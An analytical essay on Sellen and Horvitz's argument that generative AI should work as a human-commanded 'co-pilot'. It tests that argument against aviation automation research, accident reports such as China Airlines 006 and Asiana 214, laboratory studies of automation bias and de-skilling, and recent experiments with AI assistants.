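# Sellen and Horvitz on Aviation's Lessons for AI Co-Pilots

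## What Sellen and Horvitz argued

An AI co-pilot is an AI assistant that supports a person who directs it, makes the critical decisions and stays responsible for the result. The term comes from aviation, where a co-pilot is a second qualified pilot who helps fly the aircraft but does not command it. In *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (November 2023), Microsoft researchers Abigail Sellen and Eric Horvitz argued that generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, should work under human command. They also argued that designers can learn how this arrangement can fail from decades of experience with autopilots and other automation.

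Sellen, whom Microsoft (2024) lists as a Distinguished Scientist and lab director, works in Cambridge, England. Horvitz works in Redmond, Washington, and in 1999 published design principles for "mixed-initiative" software, in which people and machines pursue shared goals. Their article argues from other people's research, and they ran no experiment for it. Sellen and Horvitz (2024) published a revised version in July 2024 as an opinion piece in *Communications of the ACM*, a professional computing society's magazine.

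They also wrote as employees of the company that had done most to put the word on products. GitHub (2021), a Microsoft subsidiary where programmers store and share code, launched GitHub Copilot in June 2021 as an "AI pair programmer", after the practice of two programmers working side by side. In September 2023 Microsoft (2023) announced a single Copilot for Windows, its office programs and its web browser, and on 15 November it gave the same name to its chatbot, Bing Chat. Sellen and Horvitz submitted their preprint the next day. Salesforce and Appian, which make business software, also sold Copilots, according to TechRepublic's *Is AI ‘Copilot’ a Generic Term or a Brand Name?*

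The products have since moved away from the original idea. Making Science Public's *From copilot to co-existence* (2026) recounts that the researcher Advait Sarkar argued in a 2024 paper, "When copilot becomes autopilot", that people were already sliding towards ceding control. In 2026, Microsoft's Jared Spataro announced in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* that the company was beginning to release a Copilot feature named Autopilot. Constantin's *‘A new OS for work’* (2026) describes it as an always-on AI agent, a system that carries out many steps of a task with little human involvement.

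### Why the human commands

Sellen and Horvitz list five properties that the metaphor implies in *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*:

- The co-pilot works under human direction and oversight.
- It converses fluently enough for people to work with it in ordinary language.
- It can have a degree of agency, and even "intrinsic motivation", in working towards shared goals.
- It can tackle a broad range of problems, but it also has a well-defined set of skills that supplement or complement the person's own.
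- It can act as a backup, helping to watch the situation and taking over tasks when the need arises.

Sellen and Horvitz rank human direction above the rest, writing that "the co-pilot is not the pilot." They reason that the pilot understands the whole flight, while the co-pilot has a workable grasp of the current task. The pilot therefore assigns and withdraws the co-pilot's duties and is responsible for the aircraft. Applied to AI, this assumes that the person knows more than the assistant, which will be truer in some offices than in others. A lawyer knows things about a client that no file contains. But Microsoft's current Copilot, as Spataro describes it, can search mail, meetings and documents across a company, and few employees have read all of those.

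In their first abstract, Sellen and Horvitz recommended a collaborative co-pilot "rather than" a mere tool, unlike writers who would keep AI as a tool. But most of their evidence concerns autopilots, which are tools, and very little concerns human co-pilots. Their main example with a human crew is the 1977 Tenerife disaster, in which junior crew members were reluctant to challenge their captain. Deference contributed to that disaster, yet Sellen and Horvitz describe their co-pilot as "subservient". The five properties do not include a duty to object, although the paper later asks for systems that alert people to problems at the right time.

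### Four lessons, starting from Bainbridge

Human factors engineering is the study of how people operate machines, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and how to design machines to suit the people who use them. Sellen and Horvitz build their four lessons on one of the field's best-known papers, Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial control rooms, with some examples from flight decks. She used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances that produces the opposite of what people expect.

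Bainbridge began with a designer who considers the human operator unreliable and automates as much as possible. This leaves the operator with the tasks the designer could not automate, usually monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Both tasks need someone who has been controlling the plant all along. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would sometimes arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over in a hurry doesn't have that time. He has also lost his timing at the controls, has trouble recalling knowledge he seldom uses, and is probably facing an unusual fault, since the automatic system could not handle it. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may require the greatest investment in training.

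Bainbridge thought a worse difficulty was that operators are given what she called an impossible task. A company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator cannot check its decisions as they happen. He can judge only whether they look acceptable, and it is hard to see what his judgement is worth if the company bought the computer because human judgement was inadequate.

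Sellen and Horvitz first draw a lesson about vigilance, which means sustaining attention while watching for rare events. Laboratory work from around 1950 suggested that vigilance fades after about half an hour. Sellen and Horvitz infer that if AI turns more jobs into supervision, people may miss the moment to step in, and may also find their work more stressful and less satisfying. The inference is plausible but loose, because someone checking an AI-written report can read it twice, while a control room operator cannot pause the plant. Bainbridge herself ended by observing that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. Her argument applies best to AI that acts continuously or produces work faster than anyone can read it.

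The second lesson concerns takeover, the moment when a person must resume control of work a machine has been doing. At that moment the person lacks situation awareness, an understanding of what the system is doing, what that means and what is likely to happen next. Sellen and Horvitz give the example of China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747 that plunged about 30,000 feet in 1985 after its crew relied on the autopilot during an engine failure. They expect a similar problem when people let AI do most of a job and then have no clear idea where or how to intervene.

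This is also the closest they come to discussing mode confusion, a mistaken belief about which operating mode an automated system is in. They never use the term, but they mention pilots who have not "understood, paid attention to, or been properly alerted to" an autopilot's actions, which describes the result of mode confusion but not how it happens. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, gives an example of how it happens. In an Airbus under what the manufacturer calls Normal Law, the flight computer overrides any command that would stall the aircraft. Under Alternate Law, which takes effect when a sensor reading is missing, for instance, that protection disappears, so a pull on the stick that would be harmless under Normal Law can be fatal. An office equivalent might be an AI assistant that sometimes answers from a company's own files and sometimes from its general training, without showing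 which it used.

De-skilling is the loss of a skill, or the failure to acquire it, because a machine does the work that would exercise it. It threatens unaided performance, which is how well a person does a task without the automated aid. Airlines respond by injecting faults in simulators, so that pilots practise diagnosis as well as manual flying. Bainbridge saw that the damage might come late, because the people who monitored the first automated plants had once run them by hand. She reported a concern that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators would never have. On AI, Sellen and Horvitz mostly ask questions. They write that "we understand very little" about how handing over parts of our work will affect our thinking, and they wonder whether people will understand their own subjects only shallowly.

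Their last lesson concerns trust. Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice, or failing to act because the machine gave no alert. Sellen and Horvitz report that accident investigators found both among pilots soon after autopilots were introduced. A related habit, automation complacency, is checking an automated system less because it has usually worked. They cite Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's study of public-sector decisions as evidence that people treat AI the same way. This danger makes the others worse, since people watch a system less closely as they come to trust it.

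### The advice, applied to a legal memo

Sellen and Horvitz group their advice under five headings but don't apply them to a worked example. Suppose a lawyer has to write a memo on whether a client may end a supply contract after three late deliveries, and her AI assistant could draft the whole memo in a minute.

Sellen and Horvitz's first concern is to keep people engaged, and they advise caution about how much a system does before a person has to step in. Here the assistant would find the termination clause and the delivery records, set out the possible lines of argument, and stop so that the lawyer could choose one before any drafting began. She would also learn where the assistant tends to go wrong, which Sellen and Horvitz think people learn through continuous interaction.

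Upholding human agency means keeping the person at the top of a clear hierarchy. The lawyer decides whether to advise the client to terminate or negotiate, and how bluntly to say so, and nothing reaches the client until the lawyer releases it. Sellen and Horvitz admit that such software is hard to build and may lose out to "simpler, easier integrations", such as a single button marked "draft memo".

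Sellen and Horvitz suggest treating the system as a coach to build users' skills. A junior lawyer would write her own analysis first, and the assistant would then point out an argument she had missed, such as that the client had accepted earlier late deliveries without protest. The memo she writes without the assistant the next month would show whether the coaching worked.

Making systems intelligible includes showing what they can do and explaining what they produce. In the memo, each statement of law would link to the clause or judgment behind it, and a notice would give the date of the newest judgment in the database. The lawyer could then see that a ruling from last week was missing.

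Sellen and Horvitz want the assistant to give calibrated confidence estimates so that users trust it appropriately. A system is well calibrated if, of a hundred citations to which it assigns 90 per cent confidence, about ninety turn out to be right. The assistant would mark the doubtful ones. Sellen and Horvitz also propose looking for automation bias in telemetry, the automatic record of how people use a program. A law firm might find that some lawyers accept every draft unchanged. That would be worrying only if the drafts contained errors, so the record is of little use until somebody has checked the drafts as well.

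These measures use up some of the time the assistant saved. Sellen and Horvitz do not estimate how much time each measure would take or how many errors it would prevent. They also offer no rule for choosing between measures that conflict, as they will when a lawyer wants both a quick answer and practice at finding it herself.

### What changed between the versions

The preprint briefly said to let users control how and when they take part in the work. In the published text, Sellen and Horvitz also said to let users control the degree of oversight, and accepted that people may prefer automation without detailed oversight for some tasks. This applies when the AI's behaviour and goals are well understood, little is at stake, and the system takes its guidance from the user's actions or from higher-level settings. Formatting the memo's footnotes would probably meet these conditions. This is a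 sensible departure from the idea that a person should always stay involved, but somebody now has to make the difficult decision in advance about which tasks are harmless, and a task can look harmless because nobody has been checking it.

In the published version, Sellen and Horvitz also argue that a recommendation can affect a decision differently depending on whether it arrives before a person has formed a view or afterwards as a critique. They think users are unlikely to notice this effect, and they call for more research on it. If timing matters as they suggest, a junior lawyer who writes a draft before reading the assistant's may reach a different conclusion from one who reads the assistant's draft first, even if both use the same software.

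Sellen and Horvitz also expanded the role of confidence estimates. In 2023 they wanted systems to use these estimates to guide output and signal uncertainty. By 2024 they wanted systems to use them to "guide, gate, and annotate" output. Gating means withholding output, so a citation below some confidence threshold would never appear in the memo. The lawyer then has fewer bad citations to check, but she can't see what the system discarded, and the gate is only as good as the calibration of the estimates.

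### Accountability without better results

Sellen and Horvitz concede a point that many advocates of human oversight avoid, that keeping a person in charge does not necessarily produce better outcomes. On predictive or diagnostic tasks, they write, the machine may be more accurate. They cite a 1996 review by Grove and Meehl, which compared expert judgement with mechanical prediction. When the machine is more accurate, human oversight is close to Bainbridge's impossible task, in which the weaker judge supervises the stronger one.

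Sellen and Horvitz defend human command on grounds of accountability rather than better results. If a human is in command, everyone knows who has to answer for the decision, and that person has a duty to consult the best sources and think through the consequences in a messy world. The argument has some force. A client who gets bad advice from a lawyer can complain to her, sue her or report her to a regulator, but can do none of this to a piece of software.

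But in their introduction, Sellen and Horvitz cite a paper by Elish that shows how the argument can go wrong. Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which responsibility falls on a person who had little control over an automated system. The human operator takes the blame and so protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

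Elish's main aviation case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot could no longer work, and the aircraft switched to Alternate Law. One of the pilots pulled the nose up into a stall, and the crew never recovered. French investigators listed the sensors, the feedback from the aircraft's systems, and the crew's training and responses among the causes, but American news outlets focused on the pilots. Elish adds that Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this aircraft.

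The rules encouraged the same conclusion. A US regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, and its wording hasn't changed in decades, though computers now do much of the flying. Regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take control. If the handover itself leads to a crash, the autopilot has still met its standard, which leaves the pilot as the only component that could have failed.

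Elish thinks it is reasonable to hold humans, including operators, accountable, since machines cannot answer to society in any useful way. She also accepts that automation has made flying much safer overall. But she objects that "human error" nearly always means the operator's error and seldom the designer's. Operators are not always blamed, however. After the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press and plaintiffs blamed the software and its manufacturer. By the time the public heard of the accidents, months of inquiry had already established the fault.

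The case for human command survives her argument, but naming a responsible person is fair only if that person has the time, information and authority to change the outcome. A lawyer with a day to examine a draft and its sources meets this condition, but one whose firm expects her to approve forty AI-written memos before lunch does not, even though the hierarchy on paper is the same. The advice on engagement and intelligibility therefore has to come first, because without it people are accountable in name only.

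Sellen and Horvitz do not state this condition, and their revision moved slightly away from it. In the preprint they wrote that humans "often bear the brunt of the blame" despite poor design, which is Elish's complaint. In the published version they added that humans "are ultimately accountable," as though that were settled. They give designers a long list of duties but no share of the accountability, a notable gap in an article by two employees of a company that sells the systems. The metaphor may widen that gap. Making Science Public reports a 2025 experiment by Petersen and Almore in which wording that presented AI systems as agents led people to hold the companies behind them less responsible for mistakes.

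### A better airplane instead of a co-pilot

Another objection is much older than the products. In *Does Ubiquitous Computing Need Interface Agents?* (1992), Mark Weiser argued against the co-pilot as a model for computing in general. Weiser, who ran the computer science laboratory at Xerox PARC, a research centre in California, asked his audience to imagine two ways of helping a pilot avoid a collision. A computerised co-pilot would call out "collision, collision, go right and down". Weiser preferred "a simpler, better airplane" that kept the surrounding traffic always present in the background of the cockpit, so that the pilot would no more fly into another aircraft than walk into a wall. He disliked the hierarchy in the assistant metaphor and complained that an assistant is "underfoot", but he allowed that an agent suits some jobs, such as filtering information.

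The software researcher Geoffrey Litt, in *Enough AI copilots! We need AI HUDs* (2025), revived the talk for designers of generative AI. A HUD, or head-up display, projects the horizon, altitude and other flight data onto a transparent screen in the pilot's line of sight. Litt could ask an AI agent to fix a bug in his program, but he has sometimes found it more powerful to have AI build a visual display of how the program runs, which lets him find the bug himself and notice other problems. He thinks routine, predictable work may suit an assistant, but a pilot who has hit a flock of birds and must land on a river needs good instruments and manual control.

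Sellen and Horvitz suggest that designers consider when it makes more sense for machines to monitor people than for people to monitor machines. They illustrate this with spelling and grammar checkers. Litt also uses the spellchecker, which underlines a mistake and leaves the writing to the writer, as his everyday example of a head-up display. The idea goes back to discussions of the flight deck around 1980, and it would relieve several of Sellen and Horvitz's worries. Someone who is still doing the work doesn't have to monitor a machine for long periods or take over suddenly, and she keeps practising her skills. So the co-pilot's defenders and critics disagree less than Litt's title implies, although Sellen and Horvitz give this suggestion only one bullet point in an article devoted to the co-pilot.

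The contract lawyer could work this way, writing the memo herself while software marks any sentence that contradicts the contract. She would lose most of the time a finished draft would have saved her, and she might still learn less than she expects. Bainbridge raised the same doubt about computer displays in 1983. People remember information better when they had to work out its meaning, so operators who take in a display without effort may not acquire the knowledge they need when conditions become abnormal.

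## Evidence from aviation accidents and laboratory tests

### China Airlines Flight 006

Sellen and Horvitz use China Airlines Flight 006 to show how badly a takeover can go. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States, had the aircraft's data recorder and interviewed the crew, so its *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) traces the failure almost second by second.

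On 19 February 1985 the Boeing 747 was nearly ten hours out of Taipei, cruising on autopilot at 41,000 feet towards Los Angeles. Its speed fluctuated in light turbulence, and the computer that managed its speed pulled the throttles back and then advanced them. Three engines regained power, but the fourth, the outermost on the right wing, stayed at low power and flamed out (stopped burning fuel) about ninety seconds later. The captain told the flight engineer to restart it immediately, although crews could not expect this type of engine to restart above 30,000 feet.

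The left wing now had two working engines and the right wing had only one, which made the aircraft turn and roll to the right. According to Boeing's training manual, pilots should correct this with the rudder, on the tail, but the autopilot could use only the ailerons and spoilers, which are movable panels on the wings. It kept the wings level by turning the control wheel further and further to the left. At 10:13:43 the wheel reached the autopilot's limit of about 23 degrees, and the aircraft began to roll slowly to the right.

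The captain was watching the airspeed fall. At about 10:14:30 he took the autopilot out of the mode that was holding altitude so that he could lower the nose and gain speed. The aircraft had already banked about 20 degrees. The speed kept dropping, so at 10:14:50 he disconnected the autopilot and took control of the aircraft, which was then banked at 64 degrees.

The aircraft rolled all the way round, with its nose at one point almost 70 degrees below the horizon, and fell 10,000 feet in about half a minute. The captain had the wheel turned to the right for several seconds, which probably made matters worse. The aircraft had entered cloud, and when the crew saw their attitude indicators (the instruments that show the horizon) spin round, they concluded that the instruments had failed. The NTSB found no evidence of this and thought the pilots had become disoriented. The captain regained control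 only after the aircraft came out of the cloud at about 11,000 feet and he could see the real horizon. He steadied it at 9,500 feet. Parts of the tail had torn off, and two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured.

The NTSB identified the probable cause as the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the flight instruments, and listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. He had left the autopilot engaged for three minutes and forty seconds, against his training. If he had been flying by hand, he would have had to make the growing correction himself and would probably have noticed it. The wheel was turning in front of him, but pilots did not normally include it in their scan of the instruments. The attitude indicator was right beside the airspeed indicator he was focused on.

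This accident supports the lesson about takeover much better than the one about vigilance. The captain knew about the engine and the falling speed almost at once, but he had no sense of how hard the autopilot was working to keep the wings level until he switched it off.

Fatigue may have played a part. It was 2:14 in the morning in Taipei, four or five hours past the captain's usual bedtime, and he had slept for about two hours in a bunk on board. The NTSB decided that tiredness, boredom and monotony had not impaired him, partly because he was alert to the situation as it developed. That reasoning isn't conclusive, because a tired pilot might well notice the speed and then fail to look at anything else.

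According to the aircraft's logbook, the same engine had lost power at high altitude on two other flights in the previous four days. Both crews restarted it at a lower altitude and continued the flight. Investigators write long reports about the flight that went wrong and only a line or two about the others, so an accident report can explain how a takeover failed but can't be used to estimate the failure rate. There are also no reports on the crashes that autopilots prevented.

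### A first officer who did speak up

Sellen and Horvitz also discuss the KLM crew in the 1977 Tenerife accident, in which two Boeing 747s collided on a foggy runway and 583 people died. The autopilot played no part in the accident. The KLM captain had begun his take-off without clearance when his flight engineer asked whether the other aircraft was off the runway. The captain said it was, and nobody questioned him further.

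Deference to the captain does not explain the Flight 006 accident. The first officer told the captain that the speed was falling and later that the aircraft was banking to the right. He called a resting flight engineer forward to help without asking, and he joined the captain at the controls during the dive. But he had been on the radio asking for a lower altitude, and his warning about the bank came late. He remembered looking up and seeing a "slight" bank, then watching the captain disconnect the autopilot. According to the flight recorder, the right wing was 64 degrees down by then.

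No one had given the first officer the job of watching the aircraft's attitude, either. The airline's engine checklists assigned him no tasks, and the captain didn't ask him to fly or to help with the engine. The NTSB found no particular failure of crew coordination, but it used the accident to press for training captains to make full use of their crews. So a duty to object, which is missing from Sellen and Horvitz's five properties of a co-pilot, would have helped at Tenerife but might have done little here. An AI assistant's warning also needs to come early and reach someone who isn't absorbed in another problem.

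### Mode confusion at San Francisco

The captain of Flight 006 knew which mode he had selected, but the pilot of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 did not understand what his mode would do. Flight 214, a Boeing 777, crashed at San Francisco in July 2013. The aircraft was too high on its approach, so the pilot selected a mode called "flight level change" to descend faster. But the crew had already set a higher altitude in case they had to abandon the landing, and the aircraft began to climb towards it. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the throttles back to idle. In that mode, pulling back the throttles left the automatic throttle in a "hold" state, and it no longer controlled the speed.

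The pilot believed the automatic speed control would still keep the aircraft from flying too slowly. The speed fell more than 30 knots below the target before the crew reacted, and the aircraft struck a sea wall short of the runway. Three passengers died. US investigators included the pilot's unintended deactivation of the speed control in the probable cause. They also blamed the complexity of the system and the way Boeing's manuals and the airline's training explained it.

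In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (2014), Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues cite the same crash as a prominent example of poor manual flying. Both descriptions fit, because the pilot misunderstood the mode, and a crew flying a clear-weather approach by hand should have noticed the speed anyway. It is hard to tell from a single crash how much each weakness mattered, which is one reason to run experiments.

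### Vigilance, complacency and bias in the laboratory

The classic work on vigilance came out of the Second World War, when radar operators were missing submarines late in their watches. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people spend two hours watching a pointer that moved round a blank dial one step each second, and asked them to report the occasional double step. He reported in 1948 that they missed about one double step in six during the first half-hour and rather more than one in four after that, so most of the decline had happened by the second half-hour.

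Mackworth's observers had no machine to rely on and no other task. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review of research on automation and attention, treats complacency about reliable systems as a problem in addition to this decline. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested complacency directly in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people flew a simple computer simulation for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, its reliability switched between high and low every ten minutes.

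After about twenty minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching what it missed. Some of these routines had constantly low reliability, so people seem to have stopped checking because the reliability was constant, not because it was high. But when Parasuraman and colleagues gave people only the monitoring task, they caught the failures very efficiently, whatever the routine's reliability. That complicates the claim that humans are simply bad at supervising machines. An employee who answers email while an AI assistant runs is more like the people who had other tasks than like Mackworth's observers, so giving her fewer things to do at once might help more than telling her to concentrate.

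Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment on automation bias in 1999. They had 80 student volunteers use a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, *Automation*, gives figures for an experiment of the same design and size. The students kept a moving target centred with a joystick and had to press the right button whenever a gauge went into the red or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. The aid announced these events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six out of 100 events and gave the wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters told the students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right.

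| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 | not applicable |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

As the last row shows, the aid made students much worse on the rare events where it failed but better overall, because it was right on the other 88. Skitka noticed that students with the aid scored almost exactly what the aid would have scored by itself, even though they had perfectly accurate gauges in front of them. Unlike the human in Bainbridge's impossible task, who has less information than the machine, these students had better information and mostly didn't look at it.

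Whether such an aid is worth using depends on how serious the different errors are. Five more correct button presses in a hundred would make it worth using if every mistake mattered equally, but not if one of its wrong instructions was to shut down a healthy engine.

Overconfidence in the aid does not fully explain the result, since the students thought on average that it caught about 81 per cent of events, when it actually caught 94 per cent. Students who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation, but it bears on Sellen and Horvitz's defence of human command, which relies on people taking responsibility seriously. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried to create that sense of responsibility in pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits by making them accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots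 who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. However, the researchers found this only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

Laboratory tasks exaggerate some features of real work and understate others. An airline would not keep using an aid for long if it was wrong on twelve events in a hundred, and students have little to lose by pressing the wrong button. But people who work for years with a system that almost never fails have far more reason to stop checking it than a student has after an hour. The experiments establish that an aid can cause these errors, because people doing the same task without one rarely made them, but we can't use them to estimate the error rate in a cockpit, let alone an office.

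### Which skills fade

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, used a Boeing 747-400 simulator to test 16 airline pilots for de-skilling. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying. Eleven at least sometimes flew by hand to keep in practice, but usually with a display that showed which way to steer. Only two sometimes practised without the display.

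The pilots drifted off speed or altitude somewhat more often when flying manually, but on the whole they could still read the instruments and control the aircraft. Casner and colleagues then took away the computer that tracks the route, so the pilots had to navigate with charts and radio beacons, as all of them had once learned to do. Nearly all could still tune a beacon and fly to it, but the pilots had trouble keeping track of where they were and what should happen next. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the approach, three descended below the minimum altitude, and only one completed the exercise without an error of this kind.

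The researchers also switched off the system that announces instrument failures and introduced three faults. Almost every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but fewer worked out what to do about it. When the altimeter lagged, five pilots never compared it with the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all of them strayed from their assigned altitude. In the last test, every airspeed reading was false, much as on Air France 447, and 15 of the 16 pilots flew on until the stall warning went off. Half of them set it off at least four times, and one pilot set it off thirteen times.

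Casner and colleagues asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors and set off more stall warnings. The researchers suspect that pilots keep these skills by following along while the computer flies, and lose them when they think about something else. The study had only 16 volunteers and no record of how well they navigated before they had computers, so it cannot prove this, but it suggests that "use it or lose it" is too simple. In legal work, the ability to draft a clean paragraph might last, as manual flying skill does, while the ability to notice that a contract and a delivery record don't agree might be at risk.

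Other studies are less reassuring about manual control. Haslbeck and colleagues had 57 pilots land a simulated Airbus by hand after a night-time flight. Seven of the 27 long-haul captains exceeded the deviation allowed in a licence test, compared with two of the 30 short-haul first officers. The captains had made about three landings in the previous month and the first officers nearly seventeen. The captains were also twenty years older on average and flew a much larger aircraft, so recent practice was not the only difference between the groups. In *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) also found that airline pilots performed below the licensing standard on basic instrument manoeuvres.

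The studies disagree partly because they measured errors differently. Casner and colleagues counted a course error only when the needle reached the end of its scale, whereas Haslbeck and colleagues applied the stricter licensing limit. Haslbeck's team also had the airline schedule nearly all their pilots at random, since good pilots may be more likely to volunteer. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hörmann extended the work to 126 randomly selected airline pilots, who flew a precision approach by hand. Recent practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school.

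### Aviation's remedies

Rehearsing faults in training has not always helped pilots. The captain of Flight 006 had handled engine failures on 11 simulator flights during his initial training, but when a real engine failed for the first time in his career, he did not follow the procedure he had practised. In Casner and colleagues' study, the seven pilots who had practised puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better than the others. The researchers think airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures, so pilots learn to handle those but not to diagnose unfamiliar ones. This is an argument for varying the planted errors when training people to use AI.

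Quicker fixes have had mixed results. In another of her experiments, Skitka had 144 students do the simulator task alone or in pairs. She told some of them that they must verify the aid's instructions, and for half of them the word "Verify" appeared beside every instruction. Neither the second person nor the reminder reduced errors. Explaining automation bias to the students beforehand reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 out of six to 2.59, but they still missed as many unannounced events. Of these measures, the printed reminder is most like the small warnings under a chatbot's answers.

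Regulators have also tried to preserve practice on real flights. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recount that in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to include manual flying in training and daily operations, after an increase in handling errors. An older kind of rule requires US airline pilots to have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days, which protects the skill that lasts best. The pilots in the 747 study all flew for US airlines and presumably met this requirement, but none of them ever practised navigating without the computer.

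In 2016 the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General audited the FAA's efforts. Gan and Gan report that the auditors found the FAA had no process for ensuring that pilots who learned to monitor automation also stayed proficient in manual flight. The FAA had recommended more manual practice three years earlier, but it also had no good way to find out how often pilots flew manually.

Collecting more data may not solve this. Airlines already monitor flight data for unusual manoeuvres, and according to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), some pilots avoid flying by hand because they don't want to trigger an alert. A law firm that searched its telemetry for automation bias, as Sellen and Horvitz suggest, would have to make sure that a lawyer who was slower or made a mistake while working without the assistant did not look worse in the data than one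 who accepted every draft.

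## Controlled experiments with AI assistants

### The study cited for automation bias

Sellen and Horvitz's evidence for automation bias with AI comes from Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2022). The paper reviews the older research on automation bias, but Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no such bias in their own three experiments.

Each participant played a member of a Dutch school board that had to let one of three new teachers go. The board had a short written assessment of each teacher from a personnel officer, and a score from 1 to 10 predicting how well she would perform. The researchers told half the participants that an algorithm had produced the scores and the other half that consultants had. Both groups heard that the scores were 95 per cent accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written assessment, so the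 scores and the assessments always conflicted. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc defined automation bias as following advice from an algorithm more often than the same advice from human experts.

| Share who dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher | Score from an algorithm | Score from consultants |
|---|---|---|
| 605 members of the public | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 members of the public | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

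Only the difference among civil servants was statistically significant, and it was the opposite of what automation bias would produce. They took part in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government resigned over a scandal in which tax officials used an algorithm that singled out families for fraud checks partly by nationality. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made civil servants wary. Civil servants who hadn't known that public bodies used algorithms showed no significant difference.

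So the study is weak evidence that people defer to AI, but it doesn't show that they check AI well either. The contradictory evidence was next to the score, whereas Skitka's students had to look away from the aid to find it. The task also had no correct answer. If the scores really were 95 per cent accurate, the large majority who overrode them may have dismissed the wrong teacher. Each person made only one decision, with an unfamiliar system, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expect deference to grow as officials get used to algorithms that usually work.

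In the second experiment, 12.3 per cent of participants dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher when she had a Moroccan surname, compared with 8.6 per cent when she had a Dutch one. The source of the score made no significant difference. The civil servants dismissed her more often when she had a Dutch surname, perhaps again because of the scandal. People who question advice only when it contradicts their prejudices are a poor safeguard, even if they often override the machine.

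### Wrong advice to doctors

Some doctors follow wrong advice from a language model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

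Doctors given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with planted errors averaged 73.3 per cent. Half the recommendations in the second group were still correct, so scores on the other three cases presumably fell by about twice the average difference.

However, every doctor in the trial had access to ChatGPT, so some of the gap may come from doctors losing good advice rather than believing bad advice. No doctor received the same wrong advice from a human colleague, so the trial can't show whether doctors trust a machine more than a person.

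One possible remedy is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Horvitz helped test this in *Who Goes First?* (2022), before he and Sellen wrote about the timing of recommendations. Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI aid. Those who had to record a provisional reading before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. They took no longer, but when they disagreed with the AI they were also less likely to seek a colleague's opinion. More recently, *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, also reported that both doctors and lay people deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it first.

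Answering before they see the AI's advice therefore seems to make people more independent, but no better at telling good advice from bad. A junior lawyer who writes her own analysis before reading the assistant's will probably accept fewer of its mistakes, but she may also keep more of her own.

### Silent defects in an agent's code

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied something closer to the work that worries Sellen and Horvitz, in which a person supervises a system that does most of the job. They had 36 people with at least basic programming skills complete six short tasks with an AI coding agent that wrote code directly into the file. The code was correct in two tasks and had an obvious fault in two others, which made the supplied checks fail. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect that broke one of the written requirements but passed the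 checks. They had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

One task was to add up the charges on members' accounts. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

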